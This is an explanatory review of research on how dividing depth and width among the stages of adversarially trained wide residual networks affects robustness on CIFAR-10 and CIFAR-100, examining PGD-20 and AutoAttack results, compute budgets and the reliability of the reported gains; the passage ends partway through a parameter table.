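# Reducing the last stage and spreading capacity across stages in adversarially robust residual networks

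## What is a stage, and where does a robust residual network keep its parameters?

A residual network is an image classifier that passes a picture through a long chain of small, similar units called residual blocks. The blocks are grouped into a few stages, and each stage works on a coarser grid of features than the one before it. These networks classify ordinary photographs well, but they can misclassify an adversarial example, which is a picture whose pixels have been changed slightly, often invisibly to a person, to raise the network's error. The most dependable known defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples instead of clean pictures.

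Most work on this defence has focused on the training method and kept the network's shape fixed. From 2021, several groups instead varied the shape to study capacity allocation, which is how to divide a fixed number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) or a fixed amount of computation among the stages.

### Residual blocks and the three stages

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual block because adding layers to a plain network made it less accurate even on the images it had trained on, which overfitting could not explain. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of validation images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. In principle, the deeper network could copy the shallower one and have its extra layers pass their input through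 unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

The remedy was a shortcut around every pair of layers. The two layers compute a correction F(x), and the block outputs F(x) + x. If no correction helps, training only has to push the block's weights towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

The layers inside a block are convolutions. A 3×3 filter computes each output value from one position on the grid and its eight neighbours, and a layer has many such filters, each producing one output channel. He and colleagues set the number of filters with two rules. Layers that work at the same resolution have the same number of filters, and the number doubles when the resolution halves. Halving the resolution lets a 3×3 filter cover more of the picture, and doubling the number of filters keeps the computing time per layer constant. A grid with half the height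 and width has a quarter of the positions, but twice as many input and output channels mean four times the work at each position.

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, this gave a network with three stages. Stage 1, nearest the input, works at 32×32 with 16 channels, stage 2 at 16×16 with 32 channels, and stage 3 at 8×8 with 64 channels. The first block in each of stages 2 and 3 halves the height and width by moving its filter two positions at a time.

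These networks were thin and could be extremely deep. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) instead multiplied the base channel counts by a widening factor k. A network named WRN-n-k has n convolutional layers and widening factor k. On CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4, with 8.9 million parameters, was more accurate than a thin 1,001-layer network with 10.2 million, and it trained eight times faster.

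WRN-34-10 became the usual test bed for adversarial training. It has three stages, with 160, 320 and 640 channels. Each stage has five blocks of two convolutions, for a total of 30. The other four layers are an opening convolution and a 1×1 convolution on the shortcut at the start of each stage, where the channel count changes.

The three stages need not have the same depth or width. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Hanxun Huang et al., 2021) describes a network by its depth, D1-D2-D3, the number of blocks in each stage, and its width, W1-W2-W3, the widening factor in each stage. WRN-34-10 has depth 5-5-5 and width 10-10-10. Changing the width to 10-10-4 leaves the first two stages unchanged and cuts the last from 640 channels to 256.

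### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the altered version x′ of an image x, with label y, that raises the loss L most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on x′. The limit ε is the most any pixel value may change. On CIFAR it is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

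Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back inside the limit, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2/255, and later architecture studies mostly use ten steps of the same size. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven times the computation of ordinary training. This is a good reason to track a network's compute as well as its parameter count.

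Three versions of the objective recur in these studies:

- SAT, standard adversarial training, is the formula above with cross-entropy as the loss. The network sees only altered images.
- TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that lie too close to the decision boundary. The loss accordingly adds cross-entropy on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and the altered image.
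- MART, which Yisen Wang and co-authors published in 2020, concentrates on images the network already gets wrong. It combines a strengthened cross-entropy on the altered image with the same kind of penalty as TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) sets the two formulas side by side.

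In TRADES and MART, the weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Shihua Huang et al., 2022) sets it to 6 for TRADES and 5 for MART. Its baseline recipe is otherwise close to that of Hanxun Huang et al., with 100 epochs of training and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 75 and 90.

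### What PGD-20 and AutoAttack test

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness under that limit, because an image counts as safe whenever the attack fails, even if a better attack would have succeeded.

PGD-20, the test that takes little compute, runs 20 gradient steps within the same 8/255 limit. Hanxun Huang et al. use steps of one tenth of the limit. Mądry and colleagues' widest CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack.

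*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how such a test can overestimate a network's robustness. One weakness is the fixed step size, which the tester has to choose and which strongly affects the result. Another is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

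AutoAttack, their replacement, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models with no random component. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full ensemble.

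Networks with plain adversarial training lost much less accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Three points is still as much as many of the differences between architectures, so a PGD figure for one network can't be fairly compared with an AutoAttack figure for another. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports even lower accuracies than AutoAttack on nearly 50 defence models, with about a tenth of the iterations.

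### The budget of WRN-34-10

A 3×3 convolution with *a* input channels and *b* output channels has 9*ab* weights. It applies all of them at every position of its output grid, so on an *H*×*H* grid it performs 9*abH*² multiplications and as many additions. The papers count each multiplication and its addition as one operation and report the total per image as FLOPs.

An ordinary block of WRN-34-10 has two 3 × 3 convolutions with equal input and output channels. In stage 1 it has 2 × 9 × 160² = 460,800 weights. The channels double at each later stage, which quadruples the weights to 1,843,200 in stage 2 and 7,372,800 in stage 3. The number of grid positions falls by the same factor of four, from 1,024 to 256 to 64, so an ordinary block takes 0.47 billion operations (0.47G) in every stage.

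The first block of each stage is a little smaller, because its input has fewer channels, and it carries the 1×1 convolution on its shortcut. In stage 3, for example, nine convolutions with 640 channels in and out hold 33.2 million weights. The one that takes 320 channels to 640 holds 1.8 million, and the shortcut 0.2 million. The same sum for every stage gives:

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Parameters | Share of parameters | FLOPs | Share of FLOPs |
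|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 160 | 2.1M | 5% | 2.15G | 32% |
| 2 | 16×16 | 320 | 8.8M | 19% | 2.25G | 34% |
| 3 | 8×8 | 640 | 35.2M | 76% | 2.25G | 34% |

The opening convolution, the normalisation layers and the final classifier add about 30,000 parameters, bringing the total to 46.2 million parameters and 6.7G FLOPs. The last stage therefore holds three quarters of the parameters and accounts for a third of the FLOPs.

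Because of this gap, two networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute. Each weight is used in 1,024 operations per image in stage 1, 256 in stage 2 and 64 in stage 3, so moving parameters towards the input raises the compute without changing the parameter count. WRN-34-R, the network that Hanxun Huang et al. arrived at, has depth 5-5-5 and width 20-20-8. Shihua Huang et al. list it at 68.1 million parameters and 19.1G FLOPs, and the uniform WRN-34-12 at 66.5 million and 9.60G. WRN-34-R therefore needs about twice the compute for nearly the same number of parameters. Nearly all of that compute is in stages 1 and 2 (about 8.5G and 9.0G, against 1.6G in stage 3).

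### Bigger meant more robust

Between 2018 and 2020, most researchers expected larger networks to be more robust. The idea goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who gave a geometric reason. A simple boundary that separates a set of points may still cut through the small boxes of permitted changes around them, so a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary, which takes more capacity.

Their experiments supported this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they began with a tiny network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. When trained on strong adversarial examples, the smallest networks learned only to give every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on them. As capacity grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one ten times wider, and they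 expected still larger networks to do better.

The view that larger models gain more from PGD training spread quickly, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, repeats it. Researchers also moved to larger networks. According to Hanxun Huang et al., several groups had gained roughly 3 to 5 pp of robust accuracy by replacing ordinary residual networks with wide ones. By 2020, the top entry they list on the AutoAttack leaderboard among models trained with extra data was a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. But they also cite earlier papers in which adding parameters within one family of networks brought only limited gains.

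Designers usually enlarge a network by widening every stage by the same factor. Parameters grow with the square of that factor, and each stage's share stays almost unchanged, so about three quarters of the added parameters are in stage 3. Going from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-12, for example, adds some 20 million parameters, about 15.5 million of them in stage 3. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison also widened every stage by the same factor, so it could show that a larger network was more robust, but not whether the last stage needed so much of the increase. It was therefore a surprise when Hanxun Huang et al. reported in 2021 that shrinking that stage could raise robust accuracy.

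## What happens when the last stage is made shallower or narrower?

Hanxun Huang et al. varied only the number of blocks and the widening factor in each stage of WRN-34-10. They trained each network with SAT on CIFAR-10 and scored it by accuracy under PGD-20 on all 10,000 test images. They searched over depth first and used the result to narrow the search over width.

### The depth grid

Each stage could have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, which gives 125 networks, all with widening factor 10. The smallest, 1-1-1, has about 7 million parameters and the largest, 9-9-9, has about 85 million. Since a block needs about the same compute in every stage, the compute of these networks depends only on their total number of blocks. Their parameter count depends mostly on how many blocks are in stage 3.

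Size turned out to be a poor guide to robustness. Networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and among networks of about 20 million parameters robust accuracy varied by roughly 6 pp. The standard 5-5-5 came 45th out of 125. These are the five best networks, with the standard one for comparison (the FLOPs follow from the block counts):

| Depth | Blocks | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
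|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 17 | 22.19M | 7.6G | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 19 | 25.88M | 8.5G | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 19 | 39.71M | 8.5G | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 15 | 21.27M | 6.7G | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 13 | 17.58M | 5.7G | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 | 15 | 46.16M | 6.7G | 87.06% | 51.43% |

All five have only one or three blocks in stage 3. The best, 9-7-1, has about half the parameters of 5-5-5 and is 2.6 pp more accurate under attack, with almost the same clean accuracy, but it has two more blocks and needs about 14% more compute.

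The comparison between 7-7-1 and 5-5-5 is cleaner because both have 15 blocks and need the same compute. They differ only in that 7-7-1 has four of its blocks in stages 1 and 2 instead of stage 3, and this change gained 1.5 pp. The 7-5-1 network gained as much over 5-5-5 with 14% less compute.

The 6 pp spread at about 20 million parameters is harder to interpret, because networks with similar parameter counts can differ greatly in compute. For example, 9-7-1 and 1-1-3 have exactly the same number of convolution weights, 22.17 million, because the two extra blocks that 1-1-3 has in stage 3 contain as many weights as the 14 extra blocks that 9-7-1 has in stages 1 and 2. But 9-7-1 needs 7.6G FLOPs and 1-1-3 only 1.9G. The 1-1-3 network scored 50% or less, and much of its deficit may come from being far shallower and using a quarter of the compute.

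In their plot of the grid, Hanxun Huang et al. also labelled the ten networks at 52.5% or above and the 20 at 50% or below. Eight of the ten best have a single block in stage 3, compared with only a fifth of the whole grid. The other two are 7-9-3 and 9-9-5. All ten have at least five blocks in both stage 1 and stage 2.

The 20 worst networks all have just one block in stage 1 or stage 2. They include 5-1-1, 3-1-1 and 1-3-1, whose last stages are as short as the best network's. So a short last stage went with high robustness only when the earlier stages were deep enough. Hanxun Huang et al. conjecture that the early layers need enough capacity to learn the adversarial examples that training adds.

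### Changing one stage at a time

The best networks in a grid search differ from the standard one in several ways. To isolate the effect of each stage, Hanxun Huang et al. started from the 5-5-5 network and varied the depth of one stage from 1 to 9 blocks while keeping the other two at five. Removing blocks from stage 1 or stage 2 steadily lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from stage 3 raised it.

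The 5-5-1 and 5-1-5 networks both have 11 blocks and need about 4.8G FLOPs, but 5-5-1 is at least 2.5 pp more robust with less than half the parameters. It has 16.7 million parameters and reaches at least 52.5% robust accuracy, while 5-1-5 has 38.8 million and reaches at most 50%.

The 5-5-1 network also beat the standard 5-5-5 by at least 1 percentage point, with 64% fewer parameters and 28% less compute. This is better evidence about the last stage than the improvement from 9-7-1, because 5-5-1 adds nothing to the other stages that could explain the gain.

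For width, they skipped the grid and ran only the one-stage controls. Each stage in turn had a widening factor of 8, 6, 4 or 2, while the other two stayed at 10 and all three kept five blocks. Together with the standard network that makes 13 configurations. In stages 1 and 2, robust accuracy fell as the factor went down to 4, then changed little between 4 and 2. In stage 3 it rose:

| Width | Channels in stage 3 | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
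|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 640 | 46.16M | 6.7G | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 512 | 33.80M | 5.9G | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 10-10-6 | 384 | 24.10M | 5.2G | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 256 | 17.05M | 4.8G | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 128 | 12.66M | 4.5G | 86.79% | 53.95% |

The width controls, like the depth controls, happen to use about the same compute. Cutting any one stage's width factor from 10 to 4 reduces the network to between 4.7G and 4.8G FLOPs, but leaves 44 million parameters if the cut is in stage 1, 38 million in stage 2, and 17 million in stage 3. Only the network with the narrower stage 3 was more robust than the standard one. According to the appendix of Hanxun Huang et al., narrowing or shortening the early stages also lowered clean accuracy, whereas shrinking stage 3 barely changed it.

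The paper takes the small drop from 10-10-4 to 10-10-2 as a sign that a last stage can be too narrow to learn properly. The depth grid could not test a last stage this small, because every network in it kept at least one stage 3 block at the full 640 channels. That one block has 5.7 million parameters, while all five stage 3 blocks in 10-10-2 have 1.7 million in total.

They settled on 10-10-4, which narrows the last stage. It was about as robust as 9-7-1 (54.28% against 54.03%), with 17.05 million parameters instead of 22.19 million and 4.8G FLOPs instead of 7.6G.

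The resulting network breaks the doubling rule, since its last stage (stage 3) has 256 channels and stage 2 has 320. Stage 3 now has 36% of the parameters, down from 76%, and accounts for 8% of the compute. Stage 2 has just over half the parameters.

### How far the reduction can go

When Hanxun Huang et al. removed stage 3 entirely (depth 5-5-0), the network was about 2 pp less robust than WRN-34-10. Depth 5-5-1 is at least 1 pp more robust than WRN-34-10, so the single block in stage 3 adds about 3 pp of robustness. Besides adding weights, that block reduces the feature grid from 16×16 to 8×8, a step that 5-5-0 lacks.

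This qualifies the paper's conclusion that extra parameters improve robustness only when they go into the shallow layers. The first block of the last stage clearly improves robustness, and so does increasing the stage's widening factor from 2 to 4, if the small difference between those two networks is real.

Next they cut depth and width together. A network with depth 5-5-1 and width 10-10-2 scored about 52%, the same as WRN-34-10, with over 70% fewer parameters. This is a good way to shrink a network without losing robustness, but it didn't raise accuracy as each cut had by itself. Narrowing the stage alone had given 53.95%, and shortening it alone had given at least 52.5%.

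Finally, they tried all 25 combinations of the five best depths with the five widths in the table above. None was more robust than 10-10-4 at the standard depth of 5-5-5. They describe the combined networks as reaching the same robustness, about 54%, with more compute.

The paper states that depth 7-9-3 with width 10-10-4 needs twice the FLOPs of WRN-34-10, but counting the network's convolutions gives about 7.5G FLOPs. That is 12% more than WRN-34-10 and 1.6 times as many as width 10-10-4 at the standard depth. The conclusion holds with either figure, because the extra compute did not improve robustness.

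Deeper early stages helped in the grid and a narrower last stage helped in the controls, so a network with both might have gone higher. The gains don't add together, which is a little surprising. Both changes may help in the same way, so that making one leaves little for the other to improve. Or about 54% may be close to the most that a network of this kind reaches with this training recipe, whatever its shape. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

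Shihua Huang et al. point out that the 2021 study's separate findings on depth and width did not work well together and never led to a rule for scaling both at once. They saw this as the study's main gap and aimed to develop such a rule.

### Scaling 10-10-4 up and down

Having fixed the proportions, Hanxun Huang et al. multiplied all three widening factors by a common ratio γ and left the depth at 5-5-5.

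| γ | Width | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07M | 0.3G | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.27M | 1.2G | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1.0 | 10-10-4 | 17.05M | 4.8G | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.33M | 10.8G | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2.0 | 20-20-8 | 68.12M | 19.1G | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The largest network here is WRN-34-R, which the paper later compares with a uniform network of nearly equal size. Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from the first fourfold increase in parameters, from 1.07 million to 4.27 million, which adds 3.2 pp. The next fourfold increase adds 0.9 pp, and the one after that, from 17 million to 68 million, adds less than 0.4 pp, with the last 30 million parameters contributing only 0.02 pp. Clean accuracy still rises by 1.1 pp between 17 million and 68 million parameters. There is therefore little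 reason to go beyond 10-10-4 for PGD-20 accuracy alone, but some reason if clean accuracy also matters.

The 5-5-2 network has less than a tenth of the parameters of WRN-34-10 and needs less than a fifth of the compute, yet it is at least 2 pp more accurate under PGD-20. However, its clean accuracy is 2.8 pp lower. The 10-10-4 network has no such loss, which makes it the fairer example of an improvement without a tradeoff.

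Robustness also flattens at large sizes in uniform WideResNets. Peng, in *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, reports that with the same kind of adversarial training, PGD-20 accuracy rises from 52.64% for WRN-22-10 (27 million parameters) to 53.74% for WRN-70-16 (267 million), a gain of 1.1 pp for ten times the parameters. Shihua Huang et al. found a somewhat larger rise, from 52.44% at 36.5 million parameters to 54.12% at 267 million. Taken at face value, 10-10-4 with 17 million parameters is more robust than the uniform network with 267 million in either set of results. However, the three groups used different code, so a difference of a point or less between groups means little.

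The table has no uniform networks alongside the scaled ones, so it shows how 10-10-4 behaves as it grows but not how its advantage over a uniform network changes. Shihua Huang et al. raise a similar objection, that the 2021 scaling rule was evaluated at only one capacity, about 68 million parameters. The table covers five sizes, but 68 million is the only one at which Hanxun Huang et al. trained a uniform WideResNet for comparison.

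### Selection on the test set and run-to-run noise

Hanxun Huang et al. ranked their networks by accuracy on the same 10,000 test images they used to report the results, and they describe no separate validation set for choosing among architectures. When a researcher picks the best of many candidates on one test, part of the winner's lead is luck that won't carry over to new images or a new training run.

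How much luck there was depends on how much a score varies when the architecture stays the same. The paper's tables give a hint, because two networks appear twice. WRN-34-10 scored 51.43% in the depth study and 52.04% in the width study, and the 10-10-4 network scored 54.28% in the width study and 54.99% in the scaling study. Clean accuracy also differs slightly between the two appearances, and it involves no random attack, so the weights must be different. The same design's score can evidently vary by 0.6 or 0.7 pp.

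Other groups' figures are consistent with this. Shihua Huang et al. trained uniform WideResNets with SAT three times each and found standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.40 pp in accuracy under PGD-20. If all 125 networks in the depth grid were equally good and their scores differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 pp, the best would still score about 1 pp above the average.

If the labels in the depth plot are complete, they support the same conclusion. The 9-9-3 network is not among those at 52.5% or above, although 9-9-1 and 9-9-5 are. The 9-5-1 network is not among them either, although it lies between 7-5-1 and 9-7-1, which are both in the top five. These gaps have no obvious architectural explanation.

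Chance variation this large could account for a good part of 9-7-1's 2.6 pp lead, and the order within the top five means very little. But chance can't explain the whole pattern: eight of the ten best networks had a single block in stage 3, and accuracy rose at each step as the last stage narrowed from 640 channels to 256. The case for a smaller last stage rests on these patterns across many networks, which are much harder to produce by chance than one high score.

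Every gain is measured against the standard network's score, which may be a little low here. Shihua Huang et al. got 52.44% for WRN-28-10, a smaller uniform network, and Peng got 53.13% for the same network. If WRN-34-10 belongs at about that level, the gain from 10-10-4 in the width study falls from 2.2 pp to between 1.2 and 1.8 pp. The 10-10-4 network would still score higher, with 63% fewer parameters.

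It is also unclear which training epoch the scores come from. Adversarially trained networks often lose robust accuracy on test images late in training, an effect known as robust overfitting, so the best checkpoint can score several points higher than the final one. The 55.35% in the scaling table matches the score of WRN-34-R's best checkpoint in the main comparison of Hanxun Huang et al., where the final checkpoint scored 51.08%. The clean accuracies in the two tables differ, so these may not be the same result. But if the searches also used best checkpoints, they may have used the test set to choose the epoch as well as the architecture, and the scores would not reflect whether a shape overfits later or less.

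It would help to know how many times each network in the 2021 study was trained. The study's checklist for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, is marked "Yes" for reporting error bars, but the study's tables give one number per network, with no spread. Readers therefore have to treat any gap under about 0.7 pp as unresolved. Shihua Huang et al. later repeated each experiment with different random seeds and reported means and standard deviations, which makes their smaller differences easier to trust.

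The networks with last-stage widening factors of 2, 4 and 6 scored 53.95%, 54.28% and 53.57%, within 0.71 pp of one another. These results support a last stage much narrower than 10, but they don't show that the 4 in 10-10-4 is the best choice. Hanxun Huang et al. acknowledge that a finer search, with fractional widening factors, might find something better.

The researchers also never varied the widths of two stages independently. A full grid over the same five factors would have needed another 112 networks, so they relied on what the depth grid had shown. The study therefore doesn't show whether a wider stage 1 would work best with a different stage 3, or whether the proportions that suit a network of 17 million parameters also suit one of 68 million. They reached 20-20-8 by doubling 10-10-4, and did not report comparing it with 20-20-4 or 20-20-12.

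## Does the gain survive stronger attacks and a fair match in size?

Hanxun Huang et al. chose the 10-10-4 proportions using one kind of training, SAT, and one attack, PGD-20. Their main comparison was between WRN-34-R, which doubles all three widths, and WRN-34-12, a uniform network with nearly the same number of parameters. They trained both networks with each of SAT, TRADES and MART, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images at the same resolution but 100 classes. They ran five attacks on every network, with the usual limit of 8/255.

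### PGD-20 beside AutoAttack

The paper scores each network at its final epoch and at the epoch with the highest PGD-20 accuracy, called the best checkpoint. These are the robust accuracies at the best checkpoints, in per cent, with the gains in percentage points:

| Dataset | Training | PGD-20: WRN-34-12 | PGD-20: WRN-34-R | Gain | AutoAttack: WRN-34-12 | AutoAttack: WRN-34-R | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
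| CIFAR-10 | SAT | 53.09 | 55.35 | 2.26 | 49.18 | 50.03 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 56.01 | 57.66 | 1.65 | 51.83 | 53.46 | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 57.95 | 59.13 | 1.18 | 51.21 | 52.48 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAT | 27.61 | 29.02 | 1.41 | 24.42 | 25.20 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 29.48 | 29.92 | 0.44 | 24.85 | 25.23 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 32.43 | 34.12 | 1.69 | 26.92 | 28.63 | 1.71 |

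WRN-34-R has higher robust accuracy than WRN-34-12 in every row under both attacks, and its clean accuracy is also higher, by 0.3 to 1.4 pp. With TRADES and MART, the robust gain is the same under both attacks to within about 0.1 pp. With SAT, it differs more between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the SAT gain under AutoAttack is well under half the gain under PGD-20, because accuracy drops 5.3 pp from PGD-20 to AutoAttack for WRN-34-R and only 3.9 pp for WRN-34-12.

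The paper doesn't explain this gap, but its GAMA results suggest a reason. GAMA is a 100-step attack that reduces the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas PGD-20 increases the cross-entropy loss. With SAT on CIFAR-10, the gain under GAMA is 0.96 pp, close to the gain under AutoAttack. So part of WRN-34-R's lead under PGD-20 seems to come from images that a margin attack breaks but a cross-entropy attack doesn't.

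This matters for the searches because they chose 10-10-4 using SAT and PGD-20. That network's measured gain over WRN-34-10 was 2.2 pp, but it might have been nearer 1 pp under AutoAttack. The paper gives no AutoAttack scores for the searched networks, so it is unknown whether their ranking would change too.

Hanxun Huang et al. summarise their results as a consistent gain of 1 to 3 pp, but under AutoAttack the six gains above range from 0.4 to 1.7 pp and average 1.1. They write in their appendix that an AutoAttack improvement of 1 or 2 pp is now enough to justify a new defence method, and three of the six gains meet that standard. Training the uniform WRN-34-12 with TRADES instead of SAT adds 2.65 pp on CIFAR-10, more than changing the shape adds in any row.

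Each score again seems to come from a single training run, so the smaller gains are individually uncertain. The evidence that WRN-34-R is more robust overall is stronger, because it scored higher in all six AutoAttack comparisons. The chance of that would be 1 in 64 if shape made no difference.

### The CW attack on CIFAR-100

The uniform network, WRN-34-12, did better than WRN-34-R under the CW attack on CIFAR-100. This attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, also aims to push the strongest wrong class above the correct one, and Hanxun Huang et al. ran a version that takes PGD steps. On CIFAR-10 its results agreed with those of the other attacks. On CIFAR-100, at the best checkpoints, WRN-34-R scored lower than WRN-34-12 by 0.56 pp with SAT, 0.67 pp with TRADES and 0.28 pp with MART. The paper describes slight decreases for SAT and MART but doesn't mention the one for TRADES, which is the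 largest of the three at the best checkpoint. With MART at the final checkpoint, the decrease is 2.33 pp, which is not slight.

The authors attribute this to using a weaker version of the attack that needs less compute. They add that margin attacks can suffer from imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack in a poor direction. They consider AutoAttack the more reliable test.

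Trained with TRADES on CIFAR-100, WRN-34-12 kept 46.19% accuracy under CW, 36.90% under FGSM and 24.85% under AutoAttack. This CW attack was therefore weaker than FGSM, which takes a single gradient step and is about the simplest attack available. An attack that misses this many breakable images can make one network look more robust than another just because it fails more often on that network.

Shihua Huang et al. later tested this more directly by retraining both networks with TRADES and running a 40-step CW attack. On CIFAR-100, the uniform network scored 26.51% and WRN-34-R 27.33%. The attack was about 20 points stronger than the earlier one, and the reversal disappeared, with WRN-34-R ahead by 0.82 pp, almost the same as its lead under AutoAttack.

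### Transfer attacks

Every attack so far used the target network's own gradients or scores. Hanxun Huang et al. also tested transfer attacks, which need no access to the target. They trained a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images, built adversarial examples against it, and measured how well the adversarially trained networks classified them.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on transferred PGD-20 examples |
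|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | WRN-34-12 | 87.09% | 85.15% |
| SAT | WRN-34-R | 88.04% | 86.10% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-12 | 84.67% | 82.97% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-R | 85.36% | 83.40% |
| MART | WRN-34-12 | 82.94% | 80.81% |
| MART | WRN-34-R | 83.75% | 81.66% |

The black-box results mostly reflect WRN-34-R's higher clean accuracy, though the paper counts them as a consistent improvement in black-box robustness. The attack lowers each network's accuracy by only about 2 points, and by about the same amount for both shapes. With SAT, both lose exactly 1.94 points, so WRN-34-R leads by 0.95 pp both before and after the attack. With TRADES, its lead shrinks from 0.69 to 0.43 pp under attack.

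The test is of some use as a check on the other attacks. If WRN-34-R owed its gain to misleading gradients, adversarial examples made on a different network might fool it where direct attacks fail, but they didn't. The check is weak, though, because examples from a network without adversarial training rarely fool one that has it.

### The same rule on VGG, DenseNet and a searched network

If a narrower last stage helps in general, it should help outside WideResNets. Hanxun Huang et al. applied the rule to three other designs, cutting the channels of the last stage to 40% and leaving the other stages alone. VGG-11 is a plain convolutional network without shortcuts, and its last stage went from 512 channels to 205. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its stage, had the same cut. The third network came from DARTS, an automated method for choosing the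 connections inside a small repeated unit, and its last stage went from 288 channels to 116. All three trained with SAT on CIFAR-10. The suffix -R marks the narrowed versions, and the scores are from the best checkpoints:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 9.23M | 77.84% | 45.46% | 40.65% |
| VGG-11-R | 5.83M | 77.34% | 45.97% | 41.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.96M | 86.07% | 54.79% | 51.00% |
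| DenseNet-121-R | 6.00M | 86.01% | 55.16% | 51.44% |
| DARTS | 6.58M | 86.55% | 54.23% | 50.74% |
| DARTS-R | 2.53M | 85.79% | 55.01% | 50.94% |

The table uses GAMA because the paper's AutoAttack and CW columns contain repeated entries. DARTS and DARTS-R have the same CW scores as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-121-R, respectively, to two decimals at both checkpoints. DARTS-R also has the same AutoAttack scores as DenseNet-121-R. The version that Hanxun Huang et al. published at NeurIPS has the same repeats. The repeated AutoAttack scores fit the DenseNet row better, because they would be unusually close to the GAMA scores for DARTS-R, but that is only a guess. The AutoAttack scores for VGG-11 are not repeated, and they rise from 39.84% to 40.65%. DenseNet-121 gains 0.20 pp under AutoAttack if its scores are correct.

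Every gain in the table is below 0.8 pp, and each comes with slightly lower clean accuracy. Individually, the gains are within run-to-run variation. The results suggest that narrowing the last stage of these networks removed 14% to 62% of the parameters without reducing robustness. That is still useful, and added compute can't explain the result, since a network that only loses channels also needs less compute. WRN-34-R doesn't have that advantage.

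### Equal parameters and twice the compute

Hanxun Huang et al. compared WRN-34-R with WRN-34-12 because they considered a comparison fair if the networks had a similar number of parameters. Counting the convolutions in each stage shows that the two networks distribute their parameters differently. WRN-46-14, a larger uniform network with seven blocks in each stage, is included because its compute nearly matches that of WRN-34-R.

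| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 3.0M, 3.1G | 12.7M, 3.2G | 50.7M, 3.2G | 66.5M, 9.6G |
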